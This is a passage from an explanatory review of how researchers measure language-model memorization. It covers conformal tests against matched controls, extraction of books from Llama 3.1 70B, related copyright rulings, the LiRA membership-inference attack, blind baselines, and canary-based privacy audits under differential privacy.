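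In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues reply that a model trained on a near-duplicate of a text has effectively seen that text. By their definition, near-duplicates count as members of the training data, so the model had memorized many of the passages it completed after exact deletion. They criticize both 2025 studies for treating some near-duplicates of training data as unseen. The criticism fits the exact-deletion experiment better than the one with stricter filters, but the drop from 40% to 1% supports their explanation.

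The remaining dispute is mostly about what the evidence is supposed to prove. A long exact completion is good evidence that a model learned the passage from somewhere, and Liu and colleagues themselves report that most completed passages were in the training data. Such a completion is much weaker evidence that the model trained on a particular document, because it could have learned a widely quoted passage, such as those from *Beloved*, from other documents that quote it.

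### Success on training text alone

Testing only training texts can make almost any procedure look like extraction. Cooper and colleagues gave a chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them word for word. It did so for 70.1% of the entries. It also repeated 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries written after its training data ended, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The model was copying from the prompt, so the 70.1% rate is not evidence that it had memorized the entries.

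In the first extraction study of a large language model, in 2020, Carlini and colleagues noted that prompting a model to repeat a sentence would satisfy their definition of extraction. They avoided this problem by using only short prompts, but some false positives remained because number sequences and repeated phrases still met the definition.

The same mistake can occur with more serious methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a model has memorized a text if some prompt shorter than the text makes the model produce it. A program searches for such prompts, which usually look like gibberish. Cooper and colleagues applied a slightly modified version of this method to Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson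 made during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The second prompt contained several words of the remark. The model may well have memorized Gretzky's line, but this test cannot show that, because it also counts Brunson's remark as memorized.

Short matches raise a similar problem. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that fine-tuned chatbots recite books absent from the fine-tuning data, counts every run of five or more matching words in its main measure. Its prompts were detailed plot summaries, which could have supplied some of those words. Cooper and colleagues point out that it did not run the same procedure on books the models had never seen. This objection weakens the study's overall percentages, but not the evidence from long verbatim passages.

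### The conformal test

Cooper and colleagues propose comparing each suspected text with matched controls, which are similar texts known to be absent from the training data. A model cannot have memorized the controls, so the probabilities it gives them show how predictable such text is without memorization. Their procedure is a conformal test, a standard statistical method that ranks a new observation among comparable ones.

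Suppose a model gives Ilse Brandt's telephone number a probability of 1 in 1,000, and a tester wants to know whether the model has memorized it. The tester collects 19 letters that the same dentist wrote to other patients after the model's training ended, each containing the patient's number. The tester then calculates the model's probability for each number given the words before it, as for Brandt's. The highest of the 19 probabilities is 1 in 2 million.

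If *N* is the number of controls, the test computes

*p̂* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1).

No control scores as high as Brandt's number, so *p̂* = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. The tester claims memorization if *p̂* is no higher than a false-positive rate chosen in advance, such as 5%.

The calculation works because, if the model had never seen Brandt's letter, her number would be one more draw from the same pool. It would be equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 20. We can also write the rule as a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 5%, the candidate has to score higher than every control, and for 10%, it has to score higher than the second-highest control. A candidate that only ties with the control it has to beat does not pass.

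The test considers only how Brandt's number ranks against the controls, so 19 controls cannot establish a false-positive rate below 5%, even though the model gives his number 2,000 times the probability of the highest-scoring control. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls. Cooper and colleagues suggest also reporting the margin, which is the number of factors of ten by which a score exceeds the threshold. For Brandt's number, the margin is about 3.3.

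The test needs no special rule for the "repeat after me" prompt. The controls score as high as the training texts, which raises the threshold, so the tester has no grounds for claiming memorization.

The false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls a tester might have drawn. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true rate for a given set will be slightly above the target 44% of the time, but at most 0.18% in 95% of cases. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a tester who checks 1,000 unseen passages at a rate of 5% should expect about 50 false claims. Under the usual correction for multiple tests, 5,000 controls can keep the chance of any false claim below 5% for only about 250 passages. This matters in a lawsuit, where an expert may search thousands of passages for a few striking matches.

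### Short and long passages from Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues compared 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2 32B's training data with 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after the training data's cutoff. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and used greedy decoding to generate the continuation.

| Length of continuation | Exact matches, training passages | False-positive floor from the controls |
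|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

Predictability alone could account for about a quarter of the ten-token matches. The comparison is almost useless with even shorter continuations, since the model produced the correct next token for 65% of the training passages and 58% of the controls. At 50 tokens, only one control matched, and it turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. These results therefore support the usual 50-token standard for extraction.

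When the researchers scored the passages by probability instead of using greedy decoding, and allowed a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ten-token continuation needed a probability above 95% to count as memorized. A 50-token continuation needed a probability of only about 1 in 110,000, because the model almost never gives a probability that high to a 50-token passage it hasn't seen. There can therefore be clear evidence that a model memorized a passage even when a tester would almost certainly fail to obtain it in 100 attempts.

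They then calculated what they call the calibrated memorization rate by subtracting the false-positive rate from the share of training passages above the threshold. It was 2.64% for 50-token continuations and 1.06% for ten-token ones, even though the longer continuations produced fewer exact matches.

The calibrated rate also helps separate memorization from the general skill of larger models, because each model has its own threshold. At a 10% false-positive rate, the calibrated rate rose from 15.8% for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to 23.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model. At a 0.1% false-positive rate, it rose from 2.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model, and was also 3.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

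### Four books and their matched controls

A study of how much of a single book a model has memorized has no larger population to sample, so Cooper and colleagues scored every overlapping 50-token passage in four books from Llama 3.1 70B's training data. For each book, they scored a later book by the same author in the same way. They set the threshold for memorization at the highest score of any passage in the later book, rounded up to the next power of ten.

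| Book in the training data | Later book used as the control | Threshold | Share of the book above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none |

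Only one passage of *Killer Instinct* exceeded its threshold, and the scores for the rest looked the same as those for the author's later novel.

This census does not give a false-positive rate, because neighbouring passages share most of their words and so are not independent samples, and because the threshold is only the highest score observed in one control book. A passage that scores just above the threshold is weak evidence of memorization, but most of the memorized text scored far above it. With thresholds 100,000 times as high, the shares for the first three books were still 55.6%, 46.4% and 28.4%.

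### Memorized text that nobody could extract

If a model has a 10⁻²¹ chance of generating a passage on each attempt, it would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of generating it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Calling such a passage extractable would be misleading, even if its probability proves that the model has memorized it.

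Cooper and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition of *extractable memorization*. A text counts as extractable only if its score exceeds a threshold set by matched controls and a fixed procedure can produce the text with a chosen probability, such as 95%, within a realistic number of attempts.

The difference is large for *The Da Vinci Code*. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the book by the first condition, but only 12.3% also met the second with a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, which requires a probability of at least about 1 in 33,000. Allowing up to five token edits raised the extractable share to 18.7%. All of the 68.5% can be used as evidence that the book was in the training data, but the smaller figures are more relevant to whether users could obtain the text.

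The smaller figures depend on the method as well as the number of attempts. A version of beam search that takes about as much computation as 20 random attempts exactly recovered passages covering 10.4% of the book. Random sampling would probably not have produced some of this text, covering 1.8% of the book, in 100,000 attempts. A passage with a low probability can therefore still be extracted if it is among the most probable continuations.

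### Where matched comparisons can fail

The test estimates how the model would treat similar texts it had not seen, whereas counterfactual memorization involves how a model trained without this text would treat it. The two may differ. Suppose one of the dentist's patients has the number 1234 5678. The model may give that number a much higher probability than any control without having memorized anything. The false-positive rate allows for a few such cases but doesn't show which they are.

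Matching is also never perfect. Wikipedia entries from 2024 may describe people and events that the model has never encountered, which could make them harder to predict than unseen entries from 2022. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be without memorization, the threshold is too low and the actual false-positive rate is higher than the stated one. For some texts, no close match exists. A tester studying the Sherlock Holmes stories has no unseen ones by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, and has to use other unseen mysteries or general English prose instead. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons if the tester reports them clearly, but the claim then holds only relative to that looser baseline.

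Contaminated controls cause the opposite error. If one of the 19 later letters gave the dental practice's number, which appears in many training documents, that control would probably score higher than Brandt's number. Her *p̂* would then double to 10%, and a tester using a 5% limit would not claim memorization. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff. Removing them raised the calibrated memorization rate for 50-token continuations from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest false-positive rate the controls allowed, about 0.02%.

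Contamination matters even more in the book census, where a single passage can set the threshold. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" and also quotes *The Hunger Games*. Cooper and colleagues removed high-scoring control passages only after tracing them to earlier sources. They used Claude to search the web, and a person verified every passage. Removing a predictable passage that was not contaminated would lower the threshold and create false claims of memorization, and an expert hired by one side in a lawsuit would have an incentive to do this.

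Like a failed extraction, a failed test does not rule out memorization, so Llama may still have memorized parts of *Killer Instinct*. Cooper and colleagues limit false positives but do not estimate false negatives, so their rates are lower bounds on what a model has memorized.

### Reproduced text in court

Courts have to decide whether copying a work to train a model is lawful, whether the model's outputs infringe copyright, and whether the model itself is a copy of the work. Reproduced text is relevant mainly to the last two questions. Lemley and Cooper review the rulings so far in their 2026 article.

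In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, brought by a German society that manages music rights, the Munich Regional Court ruled in November 2025 that ChatGPT had infringed copyright by reproducing song lyrics. It also found that the model contained a copy of the memorized lyrics. That decision was under appeal when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Also in November 2025, the English High Court held in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The two cases involved different kinds of models and different evidence, which may partly explain the conflict between the rulings.

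American courts have not yet decided whether a model can be a copy of what it has memorized. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, both from 2025, federal district courts in California held that training on the authors' books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The *Kadrey* court stressed that the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. These rulings concern the copies that developers made for training. The developers did not deny making them, so the authors did not need to prove memorization to establish that copying. The *Kadrey* court also rejected the argument that the Llama models were infringing adaptations of the books simply because the models had learned from them, calling it "nonsensical".

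Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to take a functional approach, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. The Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is fixed stably enough for people to perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. Llama 3.1 70B would probably meet this test for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, since the same short prompt yields nearly the whole book every time. It probably would not meet it for *Sandman Slim*, whose author was a plaintiff in *Kadrey*.

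It is harder to decide whether a model contains a work that it reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a model produces a protected passage once in 1,000 attempts, the other 999 outputs were not stored in advance, and it seems odd to say that only the infringing one was. By the same reasoning, Microsoft Word does not contain every book that someone could type with it. But the protected passage may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each of the other outputs only 1 in 100 million, and memorization explains the difference. Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that such a model has memorized the passage in the technical sense but does not contain a copy in the legal sense. On this view, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could realistically extract would matter more in court than the 68.5% that the model has memorized.

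This rule would make a model's legal status depend on the state of extraction research. A passage that takes 1,000 random attempts to extract may appear immediately under beam search, so a better method could turn a lawful model into an infringing one without any change to its weights. The US Copyright Office takes the broader view that any work contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy. Lemley and Cooper note that the Office cited no case in support. Their article discloses that Lemley previously represented the defendants in both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*.

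If a model counts as a copy of a work, it could infringe copyright even if it never outputs that work. Every download of an openly released model would then create another copy, while a company that keeps its model on its own servers would make far fewer. Courts can also order infringing copies destroyed. A developer could still argue that the copying was fair use, or that a copy almost nobody can extract is too trivial to count. Lemley and Cooper would prefer a rule based on what a model outputs, but they think Congress or the courts would have to extend current law to adopt one.

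## Can one tell whether a given text was in the training data?

Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but the model cannot reproduce the book, so extraction gives Kadrey no evidence that Meta used it. Membership inference might provide some, because it tests for fainter effects of training. Researchers call such tests attacks, even when an author or auditor runs them.

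### The loss threshold

The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a text and classifies the text as a member of the training data if the loss is below a fixed threshold. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so members have lower losses on average.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested an attack that guesses an image was in the training data if the model's loss on it is low. On an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, the attack was correct for about 60% of the images, compared with 50% for random guessing. But only 48% of the 1% of images with the lowest losses, which the attack rated most likely to be members, had been in the training data. None of the 1% with the highest losses had been. A high loss is therefore good evidence that an image was not in the training data, but a low loss is poor evidence that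 it was, because many images are easy enough for a model to classify correctly without training on them.

Accuracy hides this weakness because it averages over confident and doubtful cases. An attack's true-positive rate is the share of members it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both this rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting the two rates against each other at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) is a common summary of how well an attack works. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

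AUC is also an average, so it doesn't show whether an attack identifies anyone with certainty. One attack might identify 0.1% of a hospital's patients with certainty and guess about everyone else, while another is right 50.05% of the time about each patient. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. At that rate, the loss threshold found none of the members in CIFAR-10.

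### LiRA

The loss threshold fails because it applies one standard to easy and hard examples alike. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, sets a separate standard for each example. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Train many reference models in the same way as the target model, each on a random half of a pool of data, so that about half of them train on the text.
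2. Compute each reference model's loss on the text. Fit one bell curve to the losses of the models that trained on it and another to the losses of those that did not.
3. Compute the target model's loss on the text, ℓ.
4. Divide the height of the first curve at ℓ by the height of the second:

Λ = *p*ᵢₙ(ℓ) / *p*ₒᵤₜ(ℓ).

The attacker declares the text a member if Λ exceeds a chosen threshold. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, if the two curves are accurate, no other test based on the same loss finds more members at the same false-positive rate.

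Suppose that models trained without a certain short story have an average loss of 3.00 on it, that models trained with it average 2.90, and that losses in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.85, it is one standard deviation below the average for models trained with the story and three below the average for those trained without it. That loss is about 55 times as likely if the target trained on the story as if it didn't, which is strong evidence that it did. A software licence might have a loss of 0.40 in every model, whether or not the model trained on it, so its likelihood ratio would be close to 1. A test that flagged any text with a loss below 1 would misjudge both texts, flagging the licence and clearing the story.

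LiRA uses the same training runs as counterfactual memorization. It also measures the spread of each group's losses, which shows whether training on a text changes the loss enough to detect in a single model. An "offline" version takes less compute. It uses only models that did not train on the text and checks whether the target model's loss is unusually low compared with theirs. An attacker can then test new texts without training new models.

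On CIFAR-10, LiRA found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. An earlier attack by Long and colleagues found 2.2%, although its accuracy of 53.5% was lower than the loss threshold's 59.4%. On text, LiRA found only 1.4% of members at the same false-positive rate when tested against a small GPT-2 model trained on each sentence 20 times.

### How far to trust a positive result

Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% may be too high when few of the candidates were in the training data. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 candidate images were. At its CIFAR-10 rates, LiRA would correctly flag 84 of those 1,000 and wrongly flag 99 of the other 99,000, so more than half of the images it flagged would be false positives.

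Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, argue that earlier evaluations overstated LiRA's strength. The evaluators tested it on models that were far more confident on their training data than on new data, and they set the threshold using knowledge of which examples were in the target model's training data, which a real attacker would not have.

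When Jebreel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with standard techniques against overfitting, the true-positive rate of LiRA, a membership inference attack, fell from 10.3% to 2.7% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. When they also started from a model already trained on other images, the true-positive rate fell to 0.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 93.6% to 94.1% with the standard techniques alone, and to 97.0% when they also used the pretrained model.

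They then set the threshold using only the reference models, aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%, and assumed that 1% of candidates were members. For the original models, on average 95% of flagged images were true members. This fell to 67% with the techniques to reduce overfitting and to 49% for models that were also pretrained.

The flagged images also changed from run to run. Across 12 runs that differed only in their random seeds, LiRA flagged 4,833 images at least once but only 367 every time. Its ranking of all the images was more consistent, with a correlation of about 0.83 between runs. LiRA may therefore be more useful for finding which kinds of data are most exposed than for accusing a developer of training on one particular example. These experiments used images and shopping records, so the exact figures do not carry over to language models.

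### Language models that see each text once

The main question for language models was whether attacks had failed because they were weak or because the models reveal little about which texts were in their training data. Most attacks on large models use no reference models, because training even one is expensive. Hayes and colleagues trained 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, to try a strong attack that does use them.

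One study used LiRA with 128 reference models per attack. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web text, in a single pass, with about 20 tokens per parameter. The AUC was highest, at 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and was only 0.553 for the largest model. Doubling the number of reference models to 256 improved the result by 0.2%, so more compute for the attack would probably not have helped much.

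The attack worked better on average when models trained on the same data more than once. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its training data. With two passes over half as much data, which kept the total amount of training the same, the AUC was 0.744. A larger model's AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. However, the extra passes did not improve the true-positive rate at the lowest false-positive rates, so the attack did not identify more members with confidence.

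The attack also detected texts more easily if they appeared late in training. For many texts, though, its result was close to chance and could change with the random seed.

### Why memorization is not a single quantity

Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA most confidently labelled as members of the training data for a model with 140 million parameters. Of these, 713 were members. For each of the 713, they calculated the probability of extracting the text by prompting the model with its first 50 tokens. The highest probability was about 1 in 100,000 per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of extracting that text. Similarly, in some of Morris and colleagues' experiments, membership inference was almost perfect even though they could not extract a single training passage.

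The two tests can disagree this much because membership inference depends on how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on how high that probability is. If training raises the probability of a 50-token passage from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻³⁰, the passage becomes ten billion times more likely, which LiRA could easily detect, but nobody will ever see the model produce it. The privacy notice in the letter from Ilse Brandt's dentist is the opposite case, because its probability is high but training on the letter barely changed it.

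Asking how much a model has memorized a text therefore makes little sense without specifying which quantity is meant. A model may recite its training data even if membership inference fails, and it may reveal whose records it trained on even if it never recites anything. The experiment by Hayes and colleagues does not show how often the two tests disagree in practice, because a small model that has seen each text once can recite very little. In larger models, heavily repeated passages may well be both recited and identifiable as training data.

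### A scaling law for the average text

Morris and colleagues derived a formula that uses a model's capacity and the size of its training set to predict how well a loss threshold identifies training texts. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of training texts found with the share of flagged texts that are training texts. In their balanced tests, a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predicted score is close to 1 when a large model trains on few texts, and falls along an S-shaped curve towards 0.5 as the dataset grows.

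They fitted the formula to small models and then tested it on two larger GPT-2-type models. For each, they calculated how many training passages should produce a given score, trained the model on that many, and measured the actual score.

| Parameters | Training passages | Predicted score | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.66 |
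| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The predictions were good at both ends of the curve and worse in the middle, where it is steepest. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, as current ones are, the formula predicts a score of 0.5. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, so one should not be able to use a loss threshold to tell whether an average passage was in its training data.

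The law behind that prediction describes only passages that appear once, because Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, which inserted documents into the training data of OLMo 2, found that evidence about a single long document was weak, but that works appearing four to eight times became testable. After further training of the kind that turns a model into a chatbot, 89% of the effect remained.

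The law also describes an average, so a few texts may be identifiable even when most are not. An attack that identified one passage in a thousand with certainty and guessed on the rest would still score almost exactly 0.5. Passages with rare words are likely candidates for identification, because Morris and colleagues' models memorized them far better than ordinary prose.

The law also doesn't cover attacks that use reference models. Hayes and colleagues trained models on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the formula predicts that a loss threshold works about as well as guessing, but LiRA, which uses reference models, still did better than chance.

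### Successes that did not depend on the model

Several papers reported much better results for attacks on large language models, with AUCs of 0.8 or more. Other organizations had trained the models, so the researchers could not hold back a random part of the training data. Instead, they compared texts that were probably in the training data with texts that could not have been, usually because they were written later.

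Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* that such comparisons can succeed without any information from the model. Their "blind" classifiers, which see only the texts, beat the best reported attack on all eight published datasets they tested. In the table, TPR is the true-positive rate at the given false-positive rate.

| Dataset | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
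|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia) | TPR at 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (books) | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal Wiki (Wikipedia) | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal ArXiv (scientific papers) | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| ArXiv, all earlier papers against one month | TPR at 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| ArXiv, one month against the next | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | TPR at 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
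| Gutenberg (books) | TPR at 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

In WikiMIA, the members are Wikipedia pages about events before 2017, and the non-members are pages about events from 2023 onwards. Checking whether a passage mentioned a date in 2023 or later beat the best attack. A classifier that looked at which words each passage contained did even better. For scientific papers, Das and colleagues guessed that a paper was a member if everything it cited was from before 2022. This identified 10.6% of the members with no false positives.

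Closer matching did not fully solve the problem. One dataset compared papers from February 2023 with papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain the name of GPT-4, which came out in the middle of that month, or a template label for a computer vision conference with a March deadline. The non-members in LAION-MI were foreign captions translated into English for the dataset, and its examples were selected to be hard to tell apart on average. Unusual examples could still be assigned to the correct group, some by a single character.

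On three of the eight datasets, the blind classifiers outperformed the attacks by less than one percentage point. The attacks may still have used some information from the models, but their reported scores are not evidence of this, because differences in date or style could account for those scores entirely.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, tried to remove these differences. They used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and chose members and non-members with similar wording and, where possible, similar quality and dates. They also discarded any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A blind classifier then had an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

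Shi and colleagues tested 18 attacks, and the best two had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these, among the simplest tested, adjusts the model's loss for how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink the text. Its AUC was 0.59 for data from the main stage of training and 0.78 for data from a later stage. The difference came from the type of data rather than the stage, as curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than anything else. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the members and non-members, the AUC of some attacks changed by as much as 0.42, even though the models were the same.

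### Can an attack prove that a model trained on a text?

Better matching makes research results more reliable, but an author who accuses a company of training on their text has to convince a sceptical third party, such as a judge. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that the author would have to show that the attack rarely flags that text in models trained without it, and that nobody outside the company can train such models. They examine three substitutes for this test and reject them all.

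The most common way to estimate the attack's false positive rate is to run it on texts written after the model's training ended. These texts differ from the author's text in date and style. The test also measures how often the attack is wrong about other texts, rather than how often it would be wrong about the author's text across models trained without it. Suppose that models trained without the author's text still have a 50% chance of giving it an unusually low loss, through some accident of training, while every other unseen text gets a normal loss. Tests on the other texts would show no false positives, but the false positive rate for the author's text would be 50%.

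An author could instead compare texts published just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This reduces the differences in style, but it works only for texts from that short period. Published cutoff dates are also unreliable. And if the developer copied a website long before the cutoff, as may happen, none of the texts published there just before the cutoff were in the training data.

The remaining substitute is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts, but the comparison is unfair because publishing a text changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and might equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan fiction about them.

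Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. One uses a canary, an artificial text placed in the data for testing. A newspaper could hide a random nine-digit number in the code of a web page, where only programs that copy the page would read it. If the model never trained on the page, the choice of number cannot have affected it. A test that checks whether the hidden number is among the 1% of possible numbers with the lowest loss therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, as in the conformal test. The random choice guarantees that the alternatives are comparable, while a tester using the conformal test has to assume this.

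Another kind of proof uses a watermark. The author writes with software that uses words from a secret, randomly chosen list slightly more often than usual, and later checks whether the model does too. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that this works when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark. A company's data might make up that much of a fine-tuning dataset, but a single novelist's books would make up far less of a large model's original training data.

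The last is verbatim extraction. If a tester tries 1,000 prompts and a billion continuations are equally plausible, a model that never saw the text has at most about a one-in-a-million chance of producing its actual continuation. In practice, nobody can count the plausible continuations, and they are not equally likely, so short or formulaic passages still need matched controls.

Canaries and watermarks must be added to a text before a developer collects it. Extraction is the only method left for a book already in circulation, such as *Sandman Slim*, and it fails.

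The argument does not apply to researchers and developers who control the training. They can choose at random which texts to include and train other models without those texts, so they can measure the false-positive rate directly. Zhang and colleagues consider membership inference sound in this setting, including for checking whether a privacy protection works as promised.

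## How does a privacy audit put a number on leakage?

A developer who controls a model's training can plant canaries in the data and measure how much the finished model reveals about them. A privacy audit expresses the result as a number, which the developer can use to compare training methods or to check whether training provided the promised level of protection.

### Canaries and exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues introduced the method in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small language model on the result. They then calculated the model's probability for the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers. The planted number was the most probable, and the next most probable were near copies of it, such as 281265117.

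Their measure, exposure, depends on the canary's rank in this list. If *R* is the number of possible values,

exposure = log₂ *R* − log₂ rank.

A number ranked first among a billion has an exposure of about 30, and one ranked in the middle has an exposure of 1. Each extra unit halves the guesses needed to find the number by trying candidates in the model's order. Because the researchers picked the number at random, a model that had never seen it would give it an exposure of 10 or more only about one time in 1,000.

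Ordinary users may not see a secret even when its exposure is high. The most probable first digit in this model was 0, so greedy decoding from the start of the number would have missed the canary. A search for the most probable complete number recovered it. Across models trained with such canaries, the search always succeeded when exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31. It also recovered three of ten real credit card and social security numbers from models trained on the emails of individual Enron employees.

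Google applied the test to Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in email and was trained on the messages of millions of users. Canaries that appeared once or a few times among a billion word sequences had negligible exposure. Even a canary inserted 10,000 times had an exposure of only about 10, far too low for the search to find it.

Carlini and colleagues found that exposure rose from the start of training and peaked when the model's loss on new text was lowest, so stopping before the model overfits would not have prevented memorization. Weight decay and dropout did not prevent it either, and only training with differential privacy did. Researchers still use exposure. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) applies it to fine-tuned language models, and *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies it to models that predict people's movements.

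### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the outcome of a computation. Let *M* be a randomized training procedure, and let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ only in that one of them includes a certain person's data. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

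Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. The second parameter, δ, is a small allowance for failure, often 1 in 100,000. If δ is zero, seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds that the person was in the data by at most *e*ᵋ, even if the attacker knows everyone else's records. The table shows the highest probability an attacker could then assign to the person being in the data, starting from even odds or a 1 in 1,000 chance.

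| ε | Largest change in the odds | Starting from 50% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 88.1% | 0.73% |
| 4 | × 55 | 98.2% | 5.2% |
| 8 | × 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

An ε of 1 protects people well, but an ε of 8 would, in the worst case, let an attacker turn a remote suspicion into a fairly confident accusation.

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a variant of stochastic gradient descent. In ordinary training, each example in a batch contributes a gradient, a list of small changes to the weights that would lower the loss on that example. DP-SGD draws each batch at random, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length *C*, and adds Gaussian noise, in proportion to *C*, to the sum of the clipped gradients.

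Suppose *C* is 1 and the letter from Ilse Brandt's dentist, with its unfamiliar telephone number, has a gradient of length 20. DP-SGD divides the gradient by 20, so the letter can move the weights no further than an ordinary example could. The added noise helps to hide that movement. A mathematical analysis then adds up what all the steps could reveal and gives an ε for the whole run. Clipping and noise also reduce accuracy, especially on rare cases, as Feldman's theory predicts.

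### Upper bounds from proofs, lower bounds from attacks

The proof gives an upper bound on leakage. An attack gives a lower bound, because a procedure that protects people well cannot allow a very successful attack. With δ at zero, the inequality implies that an attack's true-positive rate is at most *e*ᵋ times its false-positive rate, so

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

If LiRA's true-positive rate of 8.4% and false-positive rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 are exact, ε is at least ln(8.4/0.1), or about 4.4. A developer who had claimed an ε of 2 for that model would have been wrong.

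When an audit's lower bound is higher than the promised ε, the proof or the software contains a mistake. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites real cases of rounding errors in computer arithmetic, poor handling of the random seeds that generate the noise, and a flawed analysis of a standard building block.

An audit that finds little leakage cannot prove that a model is safe, because a better attack or different canaries might have found more. In *The Secret Sharer*, differentially private training reduced the canary's exposure from 31 to about 3 or less, even with so little noise that the proven ε was a billion, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee. Either the proof was far too pessimistic or the test was too weak, and the measurement alone cannot show which.

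### One training run instead of hundreds

The definition suggests an obvious audit: train many models with a canary and many without it, and see how well an attack can tell the two groups apart. But each run then supplies only one observation, so an audit needs hundreds or thousands of runs. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, get many observations from a single run:

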